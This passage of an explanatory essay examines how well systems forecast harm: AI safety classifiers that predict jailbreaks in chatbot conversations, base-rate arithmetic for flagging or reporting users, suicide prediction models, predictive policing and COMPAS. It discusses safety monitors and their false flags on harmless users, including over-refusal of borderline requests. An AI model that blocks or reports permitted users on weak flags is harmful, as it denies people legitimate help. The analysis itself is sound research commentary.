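Some of these scores are based on very few cases. Qwen3-8B, the other model in the study, refused most of the risky prompts. On one set it gave only nine answers that all the judges considered harmful, and the researchers had to divide those nine between training, tuning and testing. ForeSight's accuracy on that set was 98.94%, the same as that of an older classifier that appears to have labeled every answer harmless.

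Wang and colleagues do not report a false positive rate either, but they describe a typical false positive. A user asks about something sensitive, the model gives a safe or evasive answer, and ForeSight predicts harm because of the topic. Blocking that answer would make little difference to the user if it was already a refusal. Treating the flag as evidence against the user would be a more serious mistake.

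### Forecasts compared with judging the actual exchange

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check what the user has asked and what the model is answering. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and uses them mainly to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The first version, published in early 2025, raised the share of real traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a successor, which judges each answer together with the conversation around it, had a refusal rate of 0.05%, or about one in 2,000. Nearly all of this traffic is harmless, so the 0.05% is close to a false positive rate.

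SafeDream's rate of 7.9% is about 160 times that of Anthropic's classifiers, but the comparison is unfair to SafeDream because the harmless conversations in its test covered the same topics as the attacks. Most real users ask about everyday things like recipes or spreadsheets, so SafeDream would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's classifiers also cover a narrower range of harms. A fair comparison would test both systems on the same real conversations for the same kind of harm.

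Still, the value of an extra turn of warning is unclear. With a detection lead of zero, a company can already check an answer before the user sees it and withhold it if it is harmful. A lead of one turn means acting while users' requests are still acceptable, and some of those users would never have asked for anything worse.

Forecasting has the strongest case when no single exchange reveals the harm, as with the hateful picture stories that people assembled from innocent-looking images. Judging each answer separately would miss these, and most of the damage might be done by the last step. SafeDream's test does not cover such cases, because the three classifiers that determined the compliance point judged only the model's latest answer. An attack therefore counted only if it eventually produced an answer that was harmful on its own, and a good check on that answer would have caught it.

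### What an earlier decision costs

Forecasting further ahead is not always less accurate. Zhang and colleagues separately examined pairs of Wikipedia discussions in which one led to an attack after the fourth comment. Using only the first exchange, their model identified that discussion in 67.4% of the pairs, which was better than its overall result, perhaps because some arguments have a bad tone from the start.

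Making a given system warn earlier usually worsens its performance. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, changed how they trained a model so that it would warn earlier. This slightly reduced its F1 score when the data was carefully labelled, but did severe damage with poorer data because the new training method spread the errors in the labels. A company that trains on its own moderators' hurried decisions would be closer to the second situation.

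SafeDream shows a similar tradeoff. When Yan and colleagues stopped the system from accumulating evidence over several turns, its average lead grew from 1.11 turns to 1.49 and its sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 93.8%. But its false positive rate also rose, from 7.9% to 13.8%, so it flagged about three-quarters more harmless conversations. The earlier warning may justify those extra false positives if the system only asks a clarifying question, but hardly if it bans the user.

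A better method can both lengthen the lead and lower the false positive rate. When the researchers removed the simulated futures, the lead fell to 0.53 turns and the false positive rate rose to 10.2%. When they simulated only attacks, without harmless futures for comparison, the false positive rate rose to 25.6%.

### What the test conversations leave out

SafeDream used harmless conversations written by GPT-4o in its test and replaced any in which one of the three classifiers found a harmful answer. This was a sensible way to keep the labels consistent, but it removed borderline cases, such as dark fiction, that are most likely to cause false positives. A false positive rate measured on these conversations may be far too low for people who write borderline material, even if it is too high for ordinary traffic.

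The tests also contain far more harm than real use does. In the studies of online arguments, half of the discussions end in an attack. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledged this limitation and suggested a stricter threshold for real use, where derailment is rare. At the same error rates, a much smaller share of flags would be correct in real use than in the tests.

A more basic problem is that the attackers in these tests are programmed to continue, so a warning on turn 4 looks correct when the harmful answer arrives on turn 6. A real user who wrote the same first four messages might lose interest, get what he needed for his novel or be put off by a cautious reply. The warning would then be a false positive, but a set of scripted attacks includes no such users. The Reddit discussions do include people who back down, and the models had false positive rates of about a third there.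 That may be partly because arguments are harder to predict than jailbreaks, but the higher rate is still a reason to doubt that SafeDream's 7.9% would hold for real users on sensitive topics.

The labels are uncertain too. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked people to read prompts that an automatic classifier had been unsure about, write down what the user was trying to achieve and judge whether the request was harmful. Their agreement on harmfulness was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their judgments matched the prompts' existing labels only 72% of the time. If people often disagree even when they can see the whole request, nobody can be very confident about what a user was going to ask two turns later.

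Wang and colleagues avoided such disputes by keeping only the answers on which three AI judges agreed. This removed 122 of Llama's 550 answers to one set of prompts, or 22%. In a separate analysis of the disputed answers, ForeSight's scores tended to rise with the number of judges who saw harm, but only weakly. The main results therefore describe the easier cases, and a company also has to decide about the disputed ones.

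None of these studies follows users beyond the conversation. Developers can reasonably try to prevent harmful answers from a chatbot, but such an answer doesn't show that the user would have acted on it. Many people who try to jailbreak a chatbot are curious or testing its limits. A one-turn lead in detection is therefore no evidence that a system can predict violence, and a company that used such a system to decide on bans or referrals would be using it for an untested purpose.

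Companies could test forecasts about conversations much better than academics can. A company could run a forecaster on a random sample of real chats without acting on its forecasts, while still refusing harmful requests as usual. It could count how many flagged users made a harmful request within, say, their next ten messages. Those who stopped or changed the subject would finally be counted as false positives. The company would have to exempt cases of apparent imminent danger, where it could not responsibly wait, but most flags are not that urgent.

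## Why are most alarms false when the harm is rare?

Suppose a chatbot company tested its forecasting system on real users and found that it caught 90% of those planning an attack and wrongly flagged only one harmless user in 1,000. Nearly every flag would still be wrong, because harmless users outnumber attackers so heavily that one in 1,000 of them is far more people than all the attackers. The share of false flags falls as the harm becomes more common, and some of the things chatbot companies look for are fairly common.

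### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the sizes of two groups. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, 100 were dangerous and 900 harmless, so the odds that a randomly chosen one was dangerous were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. To find the odds among the flagged conversations, multiply the first group by the sensitivity and the second by the false positive rate. This gives Bayes' rule:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

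Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. In that example it was 80% divided by 10%, or 8, so a flag raised the odds from 1:9 to 8:9. Those odds mean eight correct flags for every nine false ones, which is the same 47% precision as before.

Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users, 90 of whom are planning an attack, and its detection system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is 900, which is extremely high, but a flag only raises the odds that a user is an attacker from about 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 11,000. The system flags 81 attackers and about 900,000 other people. If the company reported everyone it flagged, the police would investigate about 11,000 innocent people for each attacker.

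For half the flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only 81 of the 900 million users, or one in 11 million. It would also be hard to check that a system was this accurate. A test on a million harmless users would probably produce no false flags even if the real rate were three times as high.

A false positive rate can be very low even when every alarm is false. OpenAI made about 15 referrals a week to the police in the third quarter of 2026. If it has 900 million users and every referral was a mistake, it wrongly referred only about one harmless user in 60 million each week. The low rate is therefore compatible with any precision, the share of referrals that are correct, from 0 to 100%.

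### Two rounds of review

Before OpenAI calls the police, its staff and then its investigators review the flag. Suppose each stage keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| After this stage | Attackers still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software | 81 | 900,000 | 0.009% |
| First review | 73 | 9,000 | 0.8% |
| Second review | 66 | 90 | 42% |

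Review shortens the list enough that the police could work through it. But 24 of the 90 attackers are not on the shortened list, because the software missed 9 and reviewers dismissed 15. The first review also takes 150,000 hours, at ten minutes a case.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the software's, which is unlikely because both judge the same words. OpenAI acknowledges that people talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts. A short story narrated by a killer with a grudge, for example, could fool a reviewer as easily as the software.

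Suppose 1% of the false flags, or 9,000, are so convincing that reviewers keep them as often as they keep true flags. After two reviews, about 7,400 harmless users remain alongside the 66 attackers, and precision is less than 1% instead of 42%. If every false flag were this convincing, the reviews would not improve precision.

The company could easily overlook this problem if it measured its reviewers' accuracy only on new flags. In the first review, staff would keep about 1.9% of the false flags, not much more than the assumed 1%. In the second, they would keep 43% of the remaining false flags, because almost half of those would be the convincing ones. A company relying on the first figure would greatly overestimate how many false flags the second review removes.

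There is little public evidence on how often reviewers make mistakes. The closest is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where psychiatrists and psychologists judging the chatbot's answers to people in serious mental distress agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. If two reviewers each wrongly kept 1% of harmless cases, independently of each other, they would disagree on only about 2% of those cases. Judging an answer is a different task from judging a user's intentions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they make a 1% error rate look optimistic.

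A second review is most useful when it adds evidence. Someone who rereads the same transcript will probably have the same impression, but an investigator who looks at the user's other chats may find an outline showing that a violent scene belongs to a novel. The police may know whether there are guns in the user's house. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second also helps, because the second reviewer might otherwise defer to it.

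### Screening the same people every week

These figures describe a single check of each user, but companies check users repeatedly. If the system screens everyone weekly and makes its mistakes at random, a harmless user has a 0.1% chance of a false flag each week and a 5% chance over a year. About 46 million harmless people would be flagged at least once during the year. Even if two independent reviews cleared all but 90 of the harmless people flagged each week, about 4,700 would remain over the year.

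The number of attackers does not grow like this. If the same 90 people were planning attacks all year, the company would find nearly all of them within a few weeks, and almost every new name after that would be a harmless user. By the end of the year, fewer than 2% of the people who had passed both reviews would be attackers, compared with 42% in the first week. Repeated screening does give the company another chance to catch the 24 attackers it missed the first time.

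In practice, however, false flags cluster, so fewer people receive them but some receive them repeatedly. A horror writer, for example, may set off the same classifier every week. A reviewer who sees five earlier flags on the writer's account may treat them as five separate pieces of evidence, although the classifier made the same mistake each time.

The company would need a weekly false positive rate of about 0.002% to keep the share of harmless users flagged in a year at 0.1%. Checking every message separately creates even more chances for error. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per message, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week has almost a 10% chance of being flagged that week. A published error rate means little unless the company also says whether it applies to messages or people, and over what period.

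### More common dangers

Signs of a mental-health crisis are much more common than plans for an attack. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied the 0.07% figure to the 800 million weekly users Sam Altman had claimed that month, which gives about 560,000 people. With the same user count, the 0.15% figure gives 1.2 million.

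The next table applies these shares to the imaginary chatbot with 900 million users, again with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| What the system looks for | Users | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planning an attack (assumed) | 90 | 81 | 900,000 | 0.009% |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 630,000 | 567,000 | 899,000 | 39% |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 1,350,000 | 1,215,000 | 899,000 | 57% |

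When the condition is much more common, the number of false flags hardly changes, but there are far more true ones. For a system this accurate, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong if more than about one user in 900 has the condition. OpenAI gives a similar example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company says it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

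OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change its estimates significantly. False flags are one possible reason. If only 0.05% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, the system in the example would flag about 0.145% of all users, and a company that counted every flag as correct would overestimate the number of such users almost threefold.

The estimates also describe what people have already written. A reviewer can confirm that a conversation contains signs of suicidal intent, but whether the person will attempt suicide has to be predicted, and attempts have a lower base rate than those signs.

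### How well doctors can predict suicide

Medical researchers have much better evidence on this kind of forecast than AI companies do, because they can compare predictions with hospital records and death registers. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models scored at least 0.80 for overall accuracy, which the reviewers considered good. But most had a precision of 1% or less for deaths by suicide, so at least 99 of every 100 people they flagged did not die by suicide in the period studied.

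*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 53 newer studies and found average likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. The paper then used Bayes' rule to calculate how a model with a ratio of 10 would perform in different groups.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
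| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

A forecast of the same quality is nearly useless in the first group and fairly informative in the last. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the models also missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models were too inaccurate for screening patients or deciding who should get treatment first, and recommended assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm.

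They also showed that imminent harm is harder to predict because it is rarer. About 6.5% of psychiatric patients harm themselves in the year after leaving hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. If a test had a likelihood ratio of 20, 58% of its alarms would be correct over the year, but only 30% over the four weeks. A chatbot company that wants to report only imminent danger faces the same difficulty, although someone about to act may leave clearer evidence.

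The likelihood ratio of 900 in the attack example is about 90 times the best of these averages. Chat logs may be more revealing than medical records, since a user may describe a plan in detail. But OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that its system comes close to 900, so the example probably overstates the software's accuracy.

Other researchers think this pessimism about suicide prediction goes too far. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found five that performed well on data other than those used to build them. Only 14 of the 167 had been tested this way, so the poor average may reflect careless research more than the limits of prediction. Two of the five, including OxMIS, were also adequately calibrated, meaning that their estimates roughly matched how often the outcome occurred. Because the outcome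 is rare, a calibrated model will still give most people a low estimate. But a doctor told that a patient has a 1% risk is less likely to overreact than one told only that the patient is "high risk".

Critics also need to compare the models with the usual alternative, a clinician's judgment. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* raises this question about guidelines that tell clinicians to avoid prediction models and rely on a broad assessment. In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report, and electronic health records*, clinicians scored only 0.67 for predicting attempts within a month and 0.60 for attempts within six months, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

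Patients' own answers did better, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. In the best one-month model, 30.7% of the patients in the highest-risk quarter attempted suicide within the month. This precision is far higher than most of the earlier figures, though probably in part because the base rate among these patients was high.

More complex analysis of existing records has achieved less. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* compared a simple model with a combination of three models that used detailed data on when events in patients' records occurred. Of the 1% of mental-health visits that the simple model scored highest, 10.4% were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days, compared with 11.1% for the combination.

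These results suggest that a chatbot company could learn more by asking a worried or angry user a question than by running a more complex classifier over the same messages. But the comparison is limited because many patients want help and have a reason to answer honestly, while someone planning an attack has a reason to lie.

### What low precision does not prove

An intervention can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic study of suicide prediction in US primary care. With a false positive rate of 5%, a safety plan with phone calls was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would attempt suicide, or 0.07% would die by it. At the 0.07% threshold, more than 1,400 people would receive the intervention for each one who would otherwise have died. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs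 more, the thresholds were 1.7% for attempts and 0.2% for deaths.

These thresholds are low because a phone call is cheap and does little harm to someone who didn't need it. A police visit can do a great deal of harm, so it requires much higher precision. How much higher depends on how the harm of a wrongful visit compares with the harm of a missed attack. Critics of suicide prediction worry that it would expose many patients to "excessive intrusion or coercion", but this is mainly an objection to what hospitals might do with the forecast. It is a weak objection to an offer of help that the patient can refuse.

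Even mild interventions burden the staff who carry them out. If almost every alarm is false, staff may stop paying attention, a problem known as alarm fatigue. They might then miss the rare alarm that is correct.

Even when precision is low, a flagged user can be much riskier than average. In the attack example, a flagged user has about a one in 11,000 chance of being an attacker, compared with one in 10 million for the average user. That risk is still very small, but it is about 900 times as high. If the company ignored the flags because nearly all were wrong, it would also ignore 81 of the 90 attackers. It could instead use the flags to decide which conversations to read or which answers to check more carefully.

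Suicide prediction shows the same pattern. Spittal and colleagues cite a study of people who had visited mental-health specialists, in which the 5% with the highest predicted risk accounted for 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicides over 90 days. Extra help for that group would reach a large share of those in danger. But the other 95% accounted for slightly more than half of the suicides, so it would be wrong to tell them they were safe.

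The precision of a flag is an average over all flagged users. The 900,000 harmless users in the example might include many who quoted violent song lyrics and a few who wrote detailed revenge fantasies. A user who names a target, sets a date and says he has bought a gun is much more likely to be dangerous than the typical flagged user. The rarity of attacks is therefore a strong reason not to ban or report people merely because software flagged them, but a much weaker reason to ignore a specific plan.

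### Managing cases instead of predicting attacks

Specialists in threat assessment often object that they aim to identify people who may pose a threat, assess them and manage their cases, not to predict attacks. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden helped establish this approach in the 1990s. If an employee frightens his colleagues, a team might talk to him and his family, find out whether he has a weapon, help with the dispute that made him angry and check on him again a month later. The team can change its mind as it learns more. If the man never attacks anyone, the team has not necessarily made a mistake, since it was working to prevent an attack.

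This is a good reply to the objection that flagging someone who does no harm is always a failure. It also describes a sensible way to act under uncertainty, because the first steps are mild and provide evidence for the later ones. But a team still has to decide whose case to manage, and that decision depends partly on predicting who might do harm.

Attacks are less rare among the cases threat-assessment teams see than among chatbot users, because those cases often come from relatives, teachers or colleagues who have noticed something wrong. Suppose that one in 100 such cases would lead to an attack if nobody intervened. An assessment with a likelihood ratio of 90, the same as one of the reviews described above, would have a precision of about 48%. If the same assessment were applied directly to the 900 million chatbot users, about one in 111,000 flags would be correct.

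Chatbot companies also have fewer ways to manage a case. They can answer more carefully, ask questions, suggest sources of help or notify a contact the user has chosen, but they can't visit the user or take away a gun. A ban, like Van Rootselaar's, ends most of the contact they need to manage the case. A referral may pass the case to people who can do more.

It is also hard to tell whether managing cases works. If a team handles 200 people and none of them attacks anyone, the team can't be sure it prevented any attacks, though its members may believe they prevented several. Even if one in 100 would have attacked without help, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 would have. If the true figure were one in 11,000, the chance would be about 98%. Researchers could learn more by comparing managed and unmanaged cases on outcomes that are common enough to measure, such as further threats or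 attempts to buy a weapon.

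## What happened when police and courts acted on forecasts of crime?

Police forces have used crime-forecasting software for well over a decade, and courts have used risk scores for longer, so researchers can compare many forecasts with what happened. In a trial in Los Angeles and England, software predicted crime locations better than police analysts did, but nearly all the places it chose had no crime. A list of people likely to be involved in shootings had little measurable effect. The best evidence for forecasting comes from a study of bail in New York, which found that judges released many defendants whom software could have identified as high-risk.

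### Forecasting where crime will happen

The American company PredPol, which later renamed itself Geolitica, sold software that divided a city into boxes about 500 feet wide and listed those where crime was most likely during the next police shift. Its method came from the study of earthquakes. One burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while, much as a quake makes aftershocks more likely. For each box, the software calculated:

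expected crime rate = long-term rate + a boost for each recent crime

The software used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Each crime raised the predicted risk, but this effect faded with time, so last night's burglary counted for more than last month's.

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared forecasting software with police analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, England. For each 12-hour shift, the software and an analyst each chose 20 boxes on a map. In silent tests, police did not send officers to patrol these boxes, and the researchers counted the crimes in them. The table gives the share of all targeted crimes that fell inside the chosen boxes.

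| Police division | Software | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software clearly outperformed the analysts, but its precision was still very low. In the Los Angeles division, it marked about 4,700 boxes over 117 days, and only 46 crimes happened inside them, so about 99% of the boxes were false alarms.

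The researchers also ran a field trial in which officers in three Los Angeles divisions patrolled the boxes on 510 test days. Each day the officers received either the software's map or the analyst's, chosen at random, and they did not know there were two kinds. At average patrol levels, patrols in the software's boxes were associated with 7.4% less crime, or 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division. The effect of the analysts' maps was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

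The 7.4% figure is less reliable than the results of the silent tests because it comes from comparing days with more and less patrol time, which the researchers did not assign at random. Officers went to the boxes when they had spare time, and they may have had more of it on quiet days. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol, and five of the seven held its stock. The founders, writing with a colleague, later conceded that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*).

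In 2018, Plainfield, New Jersey, accidentally ran a silent test of predictive policing software. Its police department paid for the software but says it never used it to direct patrols. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of the predictions with crime reports from the same ten months. Fewer than 100 correctly predicted the type, place and shift of a reported crime, a precision of less than 0.5%. For burglary, precision was 0.1%.

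Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in that period, while the software made 80 predictions a day. If each crime had matched a single prediction, about 1.4% of the predictions would have been right. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that the software anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, so its sensitivity was 10%, higher than its precision. Some predictions may also have matched unreported crimes, because Americans report fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police. Twice as many matches would still have left precision below 1%.

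An officer who followed the map would therefore have found nothing at more than 99 of every 100 boxes. That error rate may be tolerable if he was going to patrol anyway. But the criminologist David Weisburd, who had favourably reviewed an early paper on the method, told The Markup that wrong predictions can still do damage, because "if you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

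A reasonable forecast can also make no difference to crime. In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, gave three districts maps of the blocks where a statistical model expected property crime over the next month. Three similar districts sent extra patrols to places where property crimes had recently occurred. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood evaluated the experiment for the research institute RAND in 2014 and found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.

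Six districts were too few to detect a modest effect, and the police carried out the plan unevenly. The monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy never took place, and officers' hours on the programme fell by more than 60%. In two of the three districts, property crime dropped by 35% compared with their controls during the first four months, when officers put in the most effort, but the improvement did not last. The maps may also have added little to what the police already knew, since the predicted blocks hardly changed from month to month. RAND noted that nobody had properly specified what officers should do in a predicted block.

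### How patrols can distort the next forecast

Forecasting software learns from the crimes that police record, and police record some crimes only because they were there to see them. If the software sends a patrol to a street where officers find drugs in a parked car, the find goes into the records, and the software raises its estimate for that street and sends the next patrol there. Drug use may be just as common a mile away, but police don't record it because they aren't patrolling there. After a few months, the data seem to confirm that the first street was the right choice.

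In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac studied predictive policing of drug crime in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived and found them spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

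A second simulation assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and it fed those finds back into the data. The algorithm's confidence that most crime was in the places it had already targeted rose steadily.

Critics objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and used crime reports instead of arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum answered that the Oakland data also included reports that had not led to an arrest, and that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because a health survey offered an independent measure of drug use. Her reply shows that the danger is general, but not that it is equally large for every crime. People usually report a stolen car whether or not police patrol nearby, but hardly anyone reports their own drug use.

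In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled how far the feedback loop can go, using one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of red and black balls. Each morning someone draws a ball and puts it back. The officer goes to neighbourhood A if the ball is red and neighbourhood B if it is black. If he finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes him more likely to be sent back.

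Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair division would send him to B about 52% of the time. But in the urn model, B's share of the visits approaches 100%, because B gains balls slightly faster, which brings more visits, which bring more balls. If the two neighbourhoods have exactly the same crime rate, the long-run division is random and depends on the starting balls in the urn, and further visits don't move it towards an equal split.

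Reports from the public reduce the effect because they arrive from both neighbourhoods every day. If reports and crimes found by patrols have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives B about 54% of the visits, close to the correct 52%. The extreme result therefore depends on using only what patrols find. But this calculation assumes that the public reports crime equally often everywhere, and The Markup cites a federal survey in which Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely than others to report crimes. Even data from public reports alone would then make their neighbourhoods look relatively more dangerous than they are.

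Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction in which the software discards a share of the crimes patrols find in each neighbourhood equal to the share of patrols sent there. Suppose crime is equally common in A and B, and 90 of 100 patrols go to A and find 90 crimes, while the other 10 go to B and find 10. The software discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. That leaves nine from each, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the true rates.

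The loop is harder to find in real patrols. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested on software days and analyst days during the Los Angeles trial. Arrests and crime were both about twice as high inside the software's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes. These results offer some reassurance that the software did not add a new bias over a few months, but they can't rule out a bias that the software shared with the analysts, since both relied on the same department's records. The Markup (2021) investigated forecasts for 38 places and found that they fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods. PredPol replied that its algorithm uses no data on race, but where people live is often a good guide to their race.

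### Lists of dangerous people

In 2013 Chicago's police began a pilot that singled out individuals, unlike forecasts about a block. It used a list of 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in a shooting, as either victim or shooter. One of them was Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence. Lum and Isaac describe how a police commander came to his home unannounced to warn him not to commit any further crimes.

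*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be victims of a shooting, so the programme seems not to have protected them. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because detectives used the list to look for suspects.

Of the 405 people murdered in Chicago during the year after the list began, three were on it, so the model missed more than 99% of the victims. About 0.015% of the city's population was murdered that year. The rate among people on the list was nearly 50 times as high, but still only 0.7%. The model was meant to predict more than murders, and its record on all shootings may have been better. The police commanders who received the names had little guidance on how to help the people listed.

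Being on the list may have endangered McDaniel. Matt Stroud reported in *Heat Listed* (The Verge, 2021) that people in McDaniel's neighbourhood took the police attention as a sign that he was an informer, and that attackers later shot him on two occasions. McDaniel blamed the list. If he was right, the forecast came true partly because the police acted on it, and a simple accuracy check would still count it as correct. Chicago abandoned the programme in 2019.

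Britain's Ministry of Justice has studied how to predict homicide, a still rarer crime, in a project with the Home Office and two police forces. The civil liberties group Statewatch published official documents about this Homicide Prediction Project in 2025. According to Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, Greater Manchester Police shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The ministry expected information about mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability to be especially useful for prediction. Officials told The Guardian that the project had used data only on people with at least one conviction, which is hard to reconcile with the data-sharing agreement Statewatch obtained.

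The ministry's stated aim was to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide", according to Euronews' *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* (2025). The ministry described the work as research only and promised a report, but it also referred to "future operationalisation" in its own documents. The project was not in operational use when it became public in April 2025. By then, the European Union already banned some predictions of this kind.

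England and Wales have fewer than 600 homicides a year among about 60 million people, or roughly one for every 100,000. If a model flagged people who were a hundred times more likely than average to kill, about one in 1,000 of them would kill someone that year. The base rate is higher among people with violent convictions, so such a model might help probation officers decide whom to see more often. Its use of health data may also deter people from asking a doctor for help if they expect the police to treat a record of self-harm as a warning sign.

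Britain already uses forecasts of more common crimes. Its Offender Assessment System, in use since 2001, rates the risk that someone will reoffend and influences sentencing, prison security levels and probation. Officials apply it to more than 1,300 people a day, according to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*. Prisoners have complained that they could not get false information in the system corrected. The Ministry of Justice's own research found that the scores were less accurate for Black offenders than for white ones.

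### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about risk scores is about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, based on criminal records and a questionnaire. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organization ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a flag.

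| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the second and third rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

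Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, pointed to the last row, which shows that flagged Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend. A judge who discounted the flags of Black defendants would therefore treat people with similar risks differently.

Both sides had calculated correctly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that their two standards of fairness conflict whenever the groups' base rates differ. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and in each group a score has a precision of 60% and misses 35% of reoffenders.

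| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 195 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 130 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

The number of people correctly flagged is 65% of the reoffenders. Since these must make up 60% of all flags, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones, which gives 217 in Group A and 130 in Group B. Group A has more wrong flags and fewer harmless people to share them, so its false positive rate is more than twice as high. Chouldechova's general formula is Bayes' rule in another arrangement:

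false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − share missed)

If precision and the share missed are the same in both groups, only the first bracket can differ, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate unless the score never flags anyone wrongly. A court could lower Group A's false positive rate by setting a higher threshold for that group, but it would then miss more of Group A's reoffenders and treat two people with the same estimated risk differently because of their group.

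The formula doesn't determine whether COMPAS is fair. It takes the base rates as given, and the Broward County rates were based on new charges, which depend on where police patrol and whom they arrest. If police catch a larger share of Black offenders, part of the 12-point difference in base rates comes from policing. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives, of either race, may also have committed crimes without getting caught.

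Scores of this kind are most reliable when they identify people who are unlikely to reoffend, partly because most of the people assessed will not commit another violent crime whatever their score. Engineering Evil's *Concerns over accuracy of tools to predict risk of repeat offending* (2012) summarizes a review in the BMJ, a medical journal, that covered 24,827 people in 73 samples. The reviewers found that such tools identified low-risk people accurately, but that the evidence did not support using them alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

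### Are judges any better?

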